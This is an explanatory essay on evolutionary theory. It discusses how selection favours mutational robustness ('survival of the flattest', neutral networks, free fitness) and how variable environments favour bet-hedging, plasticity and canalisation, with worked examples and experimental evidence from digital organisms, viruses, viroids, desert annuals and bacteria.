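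Cases like this lead Birch to use the sceptical argument in reverse. Population genetics shows that selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, so maximisation is a poor starting assumption. But if a trait turns out to be close to optimal, those conditions, or something near them, probably held while it evolved. He therefore proposes that theorists look for conditional principles instead of a universal one. They would start from a given maximisation problem and ask what mating pattern, mutation rate, social structure and degree of genetic malleability would lead selection to solve it.

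The cooperators and defectors illustrate one such condition. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but half of each type's pairings are guaranteed to be with its own type, as might happen among close kin, and the other half are random. Starting from equal numbers, a cooperator can now expect ½ × 3 + ½ × 1.5 = 2.25 offspring, and a defector ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Cooperators spread at every mixture, and mean fitness rises from 2.125 to 3, the highest value possible. Changing only who meets whom therefore makes selection maximise mean fitness in a population where it would otherwise minimise it.

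Most biologists rarely know whether the relevant conditions hold, because they seldom know which genes underlie a behaviour. They rely on what Grafen named the phenotypic gambit, the assumption that the genetic details won't matter. Birch thinks this assumption is sensible for generating hypotheses but poor for establishing them. Parker's model makes it credible that selection on males' rate of fertilisation shaped how long dung flies mate. By Birch's standard, this remains a hypothesis until someone finds out how copulation time is inherited and whether the genes involved would have let selection reach the optimum.

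## How selection favours robustness to mutation

Harmful mutations lower mean fitness only slightly when mutations are rare. But when most offspring carry a new mutation, a lineage that tolerates mutations well can displace one that reproduces faster, because it loses less fitness to them.

### Why selection acts on clouds of genotypes

In *Evolution of mutational robustness*, Wilke and Adami (2003) explain the mechanism with two asexual strains in which every mutation is either lethal or neutral (has no effect on fitness). One mutation in ten is neutral in strain A, and one in five in strain B. Both strains reproduce at the same rate, and half of all offspring carry a mutation. Out of 100 offspring, strain A has 50 without a mutation and 5 with a neutral one, so 55 survive. Strain B has 50 and 10, so 60 survive. B therefore grows about 9 per cent faster per generation.

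If every offspring carried a mutation, 20 in 100 of B's offspring would survive, compared with 10 in 100 of A's, so B would grow twice as fast. An advantage this large can outweigh a difference in copying speed. Suppose that A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B. When half of the offspring are mutants, A still grows faster, by 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.825 to 0.6. B grows faster only when more than about 91 per cent of offspring carry a mutation. When all of them do, B leads by 0.2 to 0.15.

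Tolerance of mutations doesn't help the parent, because the mutations occur in its offspring. B keeps its lead only because those offspring inherit the tolerance. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, finds that robustness cannot evolve under "house of cards" mutation, in which a mutant's fitness is independent of its parent's.

The two strains are simpler than real lineages, because all the survivors in each are equally tolerant. In proteins, for example, one neutral mutation can strengthen the structure so much that many later mutations become harmless. A lineage soon becomes a cloud of related genotypes, some more tolerant than others, that keep mutating into one another. How common a genotype becomes depends partly on how fast it reproduces and partly on how often its neighbours produce it. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the theory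 of these clouds in the 1970s, partly with Peter Schuster, and biologists call them quasispecies. Channon, Aston and colleagues (2011), in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, write Eigen's equation as

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j x_j f_j q_{ji} - \phi x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population with genotype *i*, and the dot marks its rate of change. Genotype *j* reproduces at rate $f_j$, and a fraction $q_{ji}$ of its offspring have genotype *i*. The last term subtracts mean fitness, φ, so the shares always add up to 1.

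The products $f_j q_{ji}$ form a table, or matrix, and multiplying the population by this matrix gives the next generation. Some combinations of genotypes, called eigenvectors, keep their proportions and only grow or shrink by a fixed factor, called an eigenvalue. A starting population is a sum of these combinations, and each grows or shrinks by its own factor every generation, so the one with the largest factor eventually makes up nearly the whole population. This largest factor, the dominant eigenvalue, is the population's mean fitness once its proportions have settled. The fitness of the best genotype is only one of the numbers that determine it. For strains A and B, the eigenvalue is copying speed multiplied by the surviving share of offspring.

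For over thirty years geneticists relied on a 1966 result that ruled out this effect. Motoo Kimura and Takeo Maruyama had calculated that, on any fitness landscape, the mean fitness of an asexual population is $e^{-\mu}$ times that of its fastest replicator, where μ is the mutation rate. Under that formula, the strain with the fastest replicator always wins if mutation rates are equal. Wilke and Adami point out that the formula assumes the fastest replicator has no neutral mutations, an assumption that Kimura and Maruyama stated clearly but later users forgot.

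### A narrow peak and a broad one

Mutations in nature range from harmless to lethal, so a smooth fitness peak is a better picture than a list of survivors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the biological theory before adapting it to AI, and gives a formula for one such peak. Genotypes are points in a space with *d* dimensions. Mutation moves each offspring a random distance from its parent, with variance σ² in every dimension. Fitness is highest at one point, where it equals $f_{max}$, and falls away on all sides in a bell curve with squared width *s*². The dominant eigenvalue is then

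$$\lambda = f_{max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

In two dimensions with a mutation variance of 1, a narrow peak with height 2 and squared width 1 has a ν of 1 and a growth rate of 2 × 2/(3 + √5), or about 0.76. A broad peak with height 1 and squared width 100 has a ν of 0.01 and a growth rate of about 0.90.

| Mutation variance | Growth rate on the narrow peak | Growth rate on the broad peak |
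|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The narrow peak wins only when mutations are small, with a variance below about 0.63. At a variance of 1, a population that started evenly split between the peaks would have more than five times as many members on the broad peak as on the narrow one after ten generations. The model tracks only proportions and leaves total numbers to outside factors such as food, so a growth rate below 1 does not mean that the population dies out.

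The result is explained by the size of the cloud around each peak, which Harris's derivation also gives. At a mutation variance of 1, the cloud on the narrow peak has a variance of 1.6, which is more than the peak's squared width, so many of its members are far down the slopes. The cloud on the broad peak has a variance of 10.5, about a tenth of that peak's squared width, so most of its members have nearly the full fitness of 1.

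These figures treat each peak separately, which is reasonable if the peaks are so far apart that mutants rarely cross between them. The effect might be stronger in a real genome than in this two-dimensional example, because mutations there can do damage in many independent ways. In twenty dimensions, with the same peaks and a variance of only 0.01, the narrow peak's growth rate drops to 0.74 and the broad peak's to 0.90.

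At the higher mutation rate, the mean fitness of a population that starts at the top of the narrow peak falls from 2 to 0.76. Each genotype's fitness is fixed and reproduction is asexual, so neither frequency dependence nor the reshuffling of genes causes this fall.

The broad peak's first inhabitants are harder to explain, because a mutant that lands there reproduces more slowly than the fastest members of the established population. According to Wilke and Adami, calculations show that the mutant still has some chance of taking over if and only if the strain it founds would outgrow the established one. That chance depends mainly on the genotypes around the mutant and little on its own copying speed. The calculations start with a mutant already on the broad peak, so they do not cover how long a population would take to produce one.

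### Survival of the flattest in experiments

In 1988, Schuster and Jörg Swetina described the switch between peaks in theory, for peaks of equal or nearly equal height. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested it with peaks that differed much more in height. Their organisms were computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for limited resources. The team founded two populations from each of 40 ancestors, in environments that were identical except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. The populations then evolved for 1,000 generations.

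In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and in two of these it was more than ten times as fast. The team made the programs in each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The fast program won at low rates in every pair, but the slow one drove it extinct at high rates. The team named this "survival of the flattest".

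The reversal in all 12 pairs is strong evidence for the theory's account of competition. It is weaker evidence of how often evolution produces slow, robust types, because the team picked those pairs for their large difference in speed, and the other 28 lacked such a difference. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (Edlund and Adami, 2004) describes how programs change as they adapt to a high mutation rate. Their instructions came to depend less on one another, so damage to one did less harm to the rest, and in many cases up to 30 per cent of mutations became neutral. The programs often lost some copying speed as they adapted.

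RNA viruses are an obvious place to look for the same effect in nature, because they can acquire about one mutation per genome per generation. In 2003 Wilke and Adami still knew of no clear experimental case. Researchers often cited a study of vesicular stomatitis virus, in which one strain took over if it made up a tenth of the starting population but not if it made up a thousandth. A population of robust competitors might have suppressed the strain when it started out rare, but drift or frequency-dependent selection could also explain the result.

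In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) ran a better test with two populations of this virus. Population A came from a genome assembled from several isolates, and population B came from a natural isolate with a long history in the laboratory. Their genomes differed at 54 positions. The team grew each population in hamster kidney cells for about 100 generations, then estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each. Population A included the fittest clones but also a long tail of very unfit ones, while population B's clones clustered around intermediate fitness.

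When the two populations competed under normal conditions, A won. The team then added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes copying errors. B did better as the dose rose, and it won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. B also gained on A as the dose of a second mutagen increased. Simulations that used only the fitness of individual clones predicted that A would win every time.

The team measured robustness directly by passing 24 lineages from each population through repeated bottlenecks of a single virus. Drift overwhelms selection in such bottlenecks, so most non-lethal mutations accumulate. The average harmful mutation reduced fitness by an estimated 44 per cent in A and 6 per cent in B. B remained the more variable population after treatment, which counts against another explanation the team considered, that B was better at keeping the mutagen out of its genome.

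The experiment shows that selection can favour robustness that already exists, but not that selection created it. The origin of B's robustness is unknown, and the team had only one robust population and one fragile one. Sanjuán and colleagues leave open whether a fragile virus could become robust through selection alone or would first need drift to carry it to a different fitness peak.

Codoñer, Daròs and colleagues (2006), in *The fittest versus the flattest*, had already reported a similar reversal in viroids, which are short loops of RNA that infect plants and code for no proteins. According to *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases*, one viroid species multiplied quickly, but relatively few of its possible mutations left the predicted folding of its RNA unchanged. The other multiplied slowly, and far more of its possible mutations left the folding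 unchanged. The fast species outcompeted the slow one in ordinary plants, but the slow one did better when the team irradiated the plants with ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. Codoñer and colleagues classed 66.5 per cent of the fast viroid's genotypes as lethal. In their computer simulation of the competition, the slow type had the higher average fitness when the mutation rate exceeded 0.059.

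The viroid result is harder to interpret than the virus result, because the two viroid species differ in much more than robustness. The slow one, the chrysanthemum chlorotic mottle viroid, was also more genetically varied, which fits with greater tolerance of mutations. But Sanjuan Verdeguer (2017) notes that earlier work had found an extremely high mutation rate in this species, so some of its variety may come from mutating more often.

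Later simulations show that a flat cloud of replicators can have little advantage over a steep one until the mutation rate nears the steep cloud's error threshold, above which a population can no longer stay on its peak. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports contests between steep and flat clouds with comparable overall replication rates. The steep clouds quickly won in every case but one, in which the mutation rate was very close to that threshold.

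### Drift through neutral networks

Robustness can also increase when every surviving genotype is equally fit. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) studies neutral networks, which are sets of equally fit genotypes linked by single mutations. Genotypes off the network are much less fit, so a genotype with more neighbours on its network has fewer harmful mutations.

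In a network of five genotypes, one is a hub linked to the other four, which have no other links. The hub has four neutral neighbours and each of the others has one, so the average genotype has 8/5 = 1.6. In a large population, many members mutate in every generation. Those at the hub lose fewer offspring to mutation, and mutations from all four outer genotypes lead back to the hub. The population settles with one third of its members at the hub and one sixth at each of the other genotypes, so the average member has two neutral neighbours. These shares are the dominant eigenvector of the table of links between genotypes, and the average of two is the corresponding eigenvalue.

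A small population gains no robustness this way. If population size multiplied by mutation rate is far below 1, each new mutation either disappears or takes over before the next one arises, so the population has one genotype at a time and moves between genotypes at random. It reaches the hub more often than any other genotype but also leaves it sooner, because four neutral mutations lead away from the hub and only one leads away from each of the others. These effects cancel out, so the population spends a fifth of its time on each genotype and its average robustness is 1.6.

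Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules 18 letters long, each with 54 possible single mutations. They listed all 51,028 sequences in one network that fold into a particular shape. On average, 12.0 of a sequence's 54 mutations kept the shape. The theory predicted that a large population would gather on sequences where more mutations keep the shape, raising the average to 15.7. The simulated populations reached this average whether they started from robust or fragile sequences. The average depended only on the product of population size and mutation rate, and reached its full value when that product was about 500.

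Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, repeated the comparison with a real enzyme, a cytochrome P450. They introduced an average of 1.4 mutations per gene in each generation and kept any variant with at least 75 per cent of the parent's activity. They evolved 22 lineages with a single sequence each, to represent the limit of a very small population, and one population with 435 sequences per generation. By the end, 50 per cent of new mutants from the large population still functioned, against 39 per cent from the single-sequence lineages. Proteins from the large population were also more stable, which probably explains much of the difference, since a stable protein can lose some stability to a mutation and still fold.

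The team ran only one large population, reasoning that large populations evolve predictably. The result is less certain than it would be with replicates, though the size of the difference agreed with the theory.

The robustness a population gains depends on the shape of its network. If every genotype has the same number of neutral neighbours, the population has no better-connected region to gather in. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* finds no significant robustness in networks that come close to this. In *The Evolution of Robustness*, Hordijk and Altenberg give an example from computer programs called cellular automata, which were evolved to make a row of cells flash in unison. Some programs synchronised most cells quickly and then removed the remaining errors. Their scores were nearly perfect by about generation 30, but the share of harmful mutations kept falling for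 the rest of the 100 generations. Other programs, which solved the task by long, convoluted routes, stayed sensitive to mutations.

Population size has the opposite effect when the flatter peak is also the lower one. Channon and colleagues simulated populations on two peaks, a narrow one with a score of 15 and a broad one with a score of 10, and let individuals exchange genes. The mutation rate at which 95 per cent of runs lost the narrow peak was about 1.2 per cent per letter in populations of 1,000, 1.08 per cent in populations of 100 and only 0.15 per cent in populations of 10, possibly because drift can wipe out the few individuals on a narrow peak. Although small populations gain no robustness by spreading over a neutral network, they may end up on flat peaks because they cannot stay on steep ones.

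### Free fitness

When mutations are so rare that the population almost always consists of one genotype, selection has no cloud of mutants to act on. Drift still carries the population away from the highest fitness some of the time. In 2005 Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh used methods from statistical physics to calculate how much time it spends at each genotype. According to *Population genetics of translational robustness*, their result holds when population size multiplied by mutation rate is far below 1. The probability of finding the population at a genotype then depends only on that genotype's fitness, the population size and the pattern of mutation.

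If mutations between any two genotypes are equally likely in both directions, this probability is proportional to $e^{2NF}$, where *N* is the effective population size and *F* is the logarithm of fitness. A phenotype that Ω different genotypes produce has Ω chances of occurring, so its probability is proportional to $\Omega e^{2NF}$. The most probable phenotype is therefore the one with the highest value of

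$$F + \frac{\ln \Omega}{2N}$$

Biologists call this quantity free fitness, after free energy in physics. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) states that evolution at equilibrium maximises free fitness instead of fitness.

The number of genotypes that produce a phenotype matters most where drift is strong, because drift moves the population among genotypes. Suppose one phenotype has a 1 per cent fitness advantage over another, but only one genotype produces it, while a thousand produce the other. In a population of 100, the fitter phenotype is present less than 1 per cent of the time, but in a population of 1,000, the odds in its favour are more than 400,000 to 1. The two phenotypes are equally likely in a population of about 350.

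*From genotypes to organisms* gives the example of transcription factors, proteins that control genes by binding to short stretches of DNA. If the best binding site is ten letters long, one sequence matches it exactly, 30 have one mismatch and 405 have two. Because so many more sequences bind less well, a population can settle at imperfect binding even when selection favours strong binding and a perfect site is only a few mutations away.

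The theoretical biologist Yoh Iwasa introduced free fitness in 1988 for populations in which several alleles are present at once. In his version, according to *Continuous and Discontinuous Phase Transitions in the evolution of a polygenic trait* (2014), free fitness is mean fitness plus the ratio of entropy to population size. Entropy measures how widely the population's possible states are spread. Free fitness obeys a counterpart of the H-theorem, a result in physics about how a gas approaches equilibrium. It therefore comes closer than mean fitness to the rising quantity that Wright and others wanted, provided genotypes have fixed fitnesses and the population has time to explore the possibilities.

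Free fitness does not measure mutational robustness, which depends entirely on whether single mutations link genotypes to one another. A thousand genotypes contribute the same amount to free fitness whether or not they are linked in this way. Under both ideas, though, the number of workable genotypes can matter as much as the quality of the best one.

The optimisation account can accommodate both results. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* objects to treating "flattest" as the opposite of "fittest". It argues that selection always favours the fittest, and that at high mutation rates a type can be the fittest because it is the flattest. This is fair if fitness means the growth of a lineage over many generations. If fitness means the number of offspring an individual produces, the slower viruses and programs were less fit but still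 outcompeted the faster ones. The prediction is the same under either definition, but the optimisation account's claim changes. Under the first, selection maximises the growth rate of a cloud of related mutants, which nobody can find by examining only the best individual.

### How far the effect reaches

Robustness gives a type a noticeable advantage only if a large share of its offspring carry mutations. If only one offspring in a thousand carried mutations in Wilke and Adami's example, strain B would grow 0.01 per cent faster than A. Drift would outweigh an advantage this small in a population of a few thousand.

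Bloom and colleagues estimate which organisms meet the condition for neutral networks, that population size multiplied by the mutation rate per protein is much greater than 1. The product is roughly 10 to 100 for typical bacterial proteins and probably much higher in many viruses, but probably too small in humans and other multicellular organisms. They conclude that many viral proteins and some bacterial ones have gained extra robustness in this way.

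A high mutation rate does not guarantee robustness, however. Sanjuán and colleagues report that RNA viruses are generally more sensitive to mutation than more complex microorganisms. Their small genomes have little redundancy, and one gene often affects several functions. Their populations are also very large, so selection can remove harmful mutants efficiently and preserve the original genotype. Robustness may become useful to these viruses mainly in special circumstances, such as treatment with a drug that raises the mutation rate.

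Montville, Froissart and colleagues (2005), in *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus*, found that φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, was less robust to mutation after evolving with frequent co-infection. During co-infection, several viruses infect the same cell, and a defective one can use proteins made by the others, so its mutations do less harm. The team took six populations that had evolved for about 300 generations, three with frequent co-infection and three with almost none. They passed ten lineages from each population through bottlenecks until each lineage had gained roughly one mutation. The lineages from the co-infected populations lost more fitness on average, and their losses varied more.

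This result fits the idea that selection for robustness weakens when something else already protects against mutations. The experiment is also better replicated than the contest between Sanjuán's two viruses, with three populations in each group. But Montville and colleagues did not establish whether the viruses that rarely shared cells had become more robust than their ancestor, so frequent co-infection may only have allowed the other viruses to lose robustness they already had.

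For organisms with lower mutation rates, the evidence is indirect. Wilke and Adami point to the genetic code and the networks that regulate genes in complex cells, which tolerate errors far better than coincidence would explain. They take this as support for selection for mutational robustness, but selection for another trait that also brings robustness could have produced the same tolerance. Protein stability is a plausible candidate. A protein selected because it keeps its shape in the heat will also tolerate more mutations, however rarely they occur.

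Hsp90, a protein found throughout life, helps unstable proteins to keep working. Wilke and Adami suggest that it also hides the effects of some genetic variation. Helping unstable proteins would be useful even in a lineage that never mutated, so Hsp90's ability to mask mutations is not evidence that selection favoured it for masking them. More complex microorganisms tolerate mutations better than RNA viruses do, although they mutate far less. If direct selection for mutational robustness were the main cause of this tolerance, one would expect the reverse.

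## How changing environments favour reliable performance

Organisms that rarely mutate still face droughts, cold winters and new enemies. A type that does very well in some years and badly in others can lose to one that is never better than mediocre, because a population's growth multiplies from year to year.

### Why growth follows the geometric mean

Suppose a specialist has a fitness of 3 in good years and 0.3 in bad ones, while a generalist has 1.2 and 1.0. If good and bad years are equally common, the specialist's average fitness is 1.65 and the generalist's is 1.1. But one good year and one bad year together multiply the number of specialists by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and the number of generalists by 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2. After 50 years of each kind, in any order, specialists have fallen to about 0.005 times their starting number, while generalists have grown to about 9,100 times theirs.

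Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, derive the general rule. If $W_u$ is the factor by which a type multiplies in year *u*, its numbers after *t* years are the starting numbers times the product of all these factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the average growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{N_t}{N_0} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{u=0}^{t-1}\ln W_u \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{E}(\ln W)$$

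The step marked by the arrow follows from the law of large numbers, which applies if the years are independent and the odds stay the same. Raising *e* to the power E(ln *W*) gives the geometric mean of fitness, which is 0.95 for the specialist and 1.10 for the generalist. The derivation assumes a large asexual population with separate generations and no crowding.

The arithmetic mean still gives the expected number of specialists, which rises by 65 per cent a year, but almost all of that rise comes from a few very lucky runs of weather. Over 100 random years, the specialist needs at least 53 good years to increase in number, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. It needs at least 57 to beat the generalist, which happens about 10 per cent of the time.

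*Non-genetic variability* (2020) gives an approximation that shows how variation lowers growth:

$$\mathrm{E}(\ln W) \approx \ln \bar{W} - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{2\bar{W}^2}$$

For a type whose fitness alternates between 1.4 and 0.8, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.058, and the exact value is 0.057. A type with a steady fitness of 1.08 grows faster, at 0.077, despite its lower average fitness. But the formula works only for small fluctuations. It gives the specialist a growth rate of 0.17, when the true value is −0.05, and so wrongly ranks the specialist above the generalist, which grows at 0.09.

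Variation does this much damage only when members of a lineage have their bad years together. If half of the specialists lived in good patches and half in bad ones, the lineage would multiply by 1.65 each year and win easily. However, Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, find that variable types are still at a disadvantage in populations of modest size.

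*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* notes that the geometric and arithmetic means are equal in a stable environment. Selection there therefore favours whichever type does best in the conditions that occur. If the specialist and the generalist start in equal numbers and every year is good, the specialist outnumbers the generalist by more than 9,000 to 1 after ten years. The generalist produces 1.8 fewer offspring a year in exchange for protection it never uses. The specialist still outnumbers the generalist in the long run if more than about 57 per cent of years are good.

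### Bet-hedging

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it lowers arithmetic mean fitness in exchange for higher geometric mean fitness. The generalist hedges compared with the specialist, because it has one phenotype that is tolerable in any year. A genotype can also hedge by producing offspring of different kinds. If 38 per cent of its offspring have the specialist's phenotype and the rest have the generalist's, it outgrows both of the pure types:

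| Genotype | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Change after 50 years of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 3 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.95 | × 0.005 |
| Generalist | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | × 9,100 |
| Mixed | 1.88 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.18 | × 11 million |

A phenotype that would die out alone is therefore valuable as part of a mixture. In any year, many offspring have the wrong phenotype for the conditions, but the mixture is still an advantage when bad years are severe, affect the whole lineage at once, and come without a reliable cue early enough to respond to.

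Annual plants in deserts are the classic case. Some of their seeds stay dormant in the soil even when conditions are suitable for germination. In 1966 the ecologist Dan Cohen worked out what fraction should germinate. In a simple version of his model, a share *p* of years are good, and each seed that germinates in a good year adds *Y* living seeds to the next year's stock. In a bad year, germinated seeds leave nothing. A dormant seed survives the year with probability *s*. If a fraction *g* germinates, numbers multiply by *gY* + (1 − *g*)*s* in good years and by (1 − *g*)*s* in bad ones. The long-run growth rate is highest when

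$$g = \frac{pY - s}{Y - s}$$

If half of all years are good, *Y* is 10 and *s* is 0.8, the best fraction to germinate is 46 per cent, and the population more than doubles over one good year and one bad year. A population with 90 per cent germination does better in good years but shrinks by more than a quarter over each such pair. With 100 per cent germination, the first bad year wipes it out. The formula also predicts less germination where dormant seeds survive well.

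The ecologist Lawrence Venable tested this kind of prediction with long-term records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. According to the Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks*, 21 years of data show that a smaller fraction of seeds germinates in species whose reproduction varies more with rainfall. In *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019) used 30 years of data on ten species to estimate how each species' chance of reproducing and its seed yield depend on rain. They then calculated the germination fraction that no rare mutant with a different fraction could beat.

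These predictions explained 69 per cent of the variance in the observed fractions. The annual survival of dormant seeds ranged from 27 to 83 per cent across the species, and species whose dormant seeds survived better kept more seeds dormant, as the theory predicts. The model usually predicted more germination than the team observed, perhaps because it leaves out some risks to seedlings. The evidence is good for a field study, but it comes from comparing species that differ in many ways, and it does not show selection changing the germination fraction within any of them.

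### Bacteria that switch at random

Some bacteria also hedge against changing conditions. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, about 0.0001 per cent of the cells in a fast-growing population of *E. coli* are persisters, which do not grow and can survive antibiotics. A population grown from a single persister contains the same small share of persisters, so they are not resistant mutants. The cells instead inherit a tendency to switch between growing and persisting.

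This insurance barely slows the population's growth, because only one cell in a million stops growing. If a drug killed every growing cell in a population of a billion, about 1,000 persisters would remain, and 20 doublings would restore the original number.

The biophysicists Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler analysed how often cells should switch. In a simplified version of the problem, the environment changes every *T* generations and a fraction *h* of offspring switch in each generation. Switching too early reduces the lineage's logarithmic growth by about *hT* over one interval. When the environment changes, only the cells that have already switched survive. Their share is roughly proportional to *h*, so their lineage loses a further −ln *h*, plus a constant. The total loss is smallest when *h* = 1/*T*. If conditions change every 1,000 generations, about one offspring in a thousand should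 switch.

In *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011) regard the link between the best switching rate and how often the environment changes as a compelling reason to treat persistence as an adaptation. The existence of different cell types is much weaker evidence, because gene activity varies randomly in almost all cells.

In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) watched random switching evolve. They started 12 lines from one strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and grew them for 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. Each round ended when colonies with a new, heritable appearance emerged. The team then discarded the common type and started the next round from a single colony of the new type. An immune system has a similar effect when it comes to recognise the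 common form of a pathogen and only rare forms escape.

For eight rounds, the lines met this demand with new mutations. In the ninth, two of the 12 lines produced bacteria that switched at random between making and not making a capsule, which gave their colonies two different appearances. The switchers lasted for the remaining seven rounds. Each line had a control that the team treated the same way, except that the team always selected the ancestral appearance. No control evolved switching.

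The team sequenced one switcher and found nine mutations. The last, in the gene *carB*, caused the switching: adding it to the immediate ancestor produced switching, and reversing it stopped the switching. The earlier mutations also helped switching evolve. When the team repeated one round of the experiment from two starting points, switching evolved in 3 of 36 lines from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 from the original strain. The *carB* mutation could make the original strain switch, but it gave that strain no benefit.

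Two details complicate the claim that selection favoured hedging. The *carB* mutation also made its immediate ancestor fitter in still broth, so hedging is a better explanation of why the switchers persisted than of how they first became common. Each new round also began from a single colony, so the switchers did not have to compete with faster-growing types. When the team repeated the regime but ignored the colony variants that switching produced, new types drove the switcher extinct every time.

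Rainey and colleagues describe later simulations in which initially rare switchers can invade despite growing more slowly, even when common types are not completely excluded and bottlenecks are less severe. The experiment therefore shows that selection can produce hedging from scratch, under conditions that some pathogens probably meet. It provides less evidence about ordinary changes in weather or food. In 2011 Rainey and colleagues still called firm experimental evidence of bet-hedging remarkably scant.

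### Plasticity and internal regulation

A genotype is plastic if it produces different phenotypes in response to different conditions. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of competing phenotype-structured populations in periodically fluctuating environments*, plasticity is the better strategy when changes are regular and organisms have time to sense and react to them, while hedging suits irregular changes.

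Suppose a plant could use soil moisture as a cue to develop the specialist's phenotype in good years and the generalist's in bad ones. With a perfect cue, its population would triple over one good year and one bad year, while the best mixed genotype's would grow by 38 per cent. The plant would still outgrow the mixed genotype if its sensing machinery reduced its offspring by 30 per cent every year.

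Real cues are less reliable. If the machinery for plasticity reduces offspring by 10 per cent and individuals make mistakes independently, the cue has to be right about 62 per cent of the time for plasticity to beat the best mixture. If a false cue misleads the whole population at once, as a warm spell in midwinter might, it has to be right about 73 per cent of the time. Plasticity also takes time. A plant that has already grown broad, thin leaves cannot easily replace them when a drought begins.

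Maintaining sensors slows an organism's growth all the time, even if it seldom needs them. In the switching example with a change every 1,000 generations, random switching reduces the lineage's growth by roughly 0.8 per cent per generation, so a sensor that reduces growth by more than this is worse than switching at random. Kussell and Leibler similarly concluded that random switching can beat sensing when the environment rarely changes.

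Internal regulation is a kind of plasticity in which some parts of the body change so that others can stay the same. When a mammal gets cold, it shivers and draws blood away from its skin, and its core temperature hardly changes. Such regulation keeps Bernard's internal environment steady through changes that come and go many times within one life, which a phenotype fixed at birth cannot follow. It also takes a lot of energy, and a resting mammal uses several times as much as a lizard of the same weight. Where conditions hardly vary, or a host keeps them stable, an organism that loses the machinery for regulation can use that energy for reproduction.

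### Canalisation

In 1942 the embryologist Conrad Waddington used the term canalisation for development that reaches the same result despite genetic or environmental disturbances. In a later experiment he heated fruit fly pupae for a few hours, and some developed without one of the small cross-veins in the wing. He bred from these flies and repeated the treatment. After about 14 generations, a few flies lacked the vein without any heating. The original stock evidently contained genetic differences that affected the vein, and normal development had hidden them. The experiment shows that development is buffered, but not that selection favoured the buffering for its own sake.

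Canalisation pays when one phenotype is best nearly all the time. The condition can be made exact. Let fitness fall away from the best phenotype in a bell curve with squared width ω², and let the best phenotype vary between generations with variance $\sigma_\theta^2$. If a genotype's offspring vary around the long-run best value with variance σ², its long-run growth rate is highest when

$$\sigma^2 = \max(0,\; \sigma_\theta^2 - \omega^2)$$

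Selection for long-run growth can favour either uniform or varied offspring, depending on how much the best phenotype varies. Suppose beetles do well within about 2 mm of the best body length (ω = 2). If the best length has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the best strategy is canalisation, in which a genotype makes all its offspring the same length. If the standard deviation is 3 mm, the offspring should vary in length with a variance of 9 − 4 = 5 mm², or a standard deviation of about 2.2 mm.

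Buffering uses materials and energy, for example to make the proteins that help other proteins fold. It also slows adaptation when the best phenotype changes permanently, because selection cannot act on genetic differences that development hides. These hidden differences can accumulate, as they had in Waddington's flies, and can become useful if a severe disturbance exposes them.

### Is robustness a form of optimisation?

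A defender of the optimisation account can reply that none of these cases needs a separate principle. Dormant seeds and persisters succeed because their lineages grow faster in the long run. On this view, maximising long-run growth produces robustness in a variable world. The same reply applies at high mutation rates, where selection raises the growth rate of a cloud of mutants, given by the dominant eigenvalue.

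The reply predicts how much robustness to expect and when to expect none. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) discusses a species that can place its offspring in two habitats. One always gives a growth factor of 0.98, while the other gives 1.2 in two thirds of years and 0.7 in the rest. A genotype that uses only the steady habitat is perfectly reliable but shrinks by 2 per cent a year. Growth is fastest when about 85 per cent of offspring go to the risky habitat. The most reliable genotype does worst here, which counts against the claim that evolution simply favours reliability.

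The mixed genotype from the earlier example still poses a problem for the optimisation account, because 62 per cent of its offspring have the worse phenotype in every good year and 38 per cent have it in every bad year. Birch's MAX-C, which requires every organism to have the best phenotype available to it, therefore fails if biologists judge the phenotypes. It can hold only if they judge the genotype's rule for producing phenotypes, which no single organism displays.

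The measure also depends on the time span. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) points out that models based on long-run growth assume an infinite horizon. The specialist has a 50 per cent chance of beating the generalist over one random year, about 38 per cent over ten and about 10 per cent over a hundred. Autzen and Okasha describe an example by the geneticist Russell Lande in which the type that eventually takes over may well be close to extinction for a long period first.

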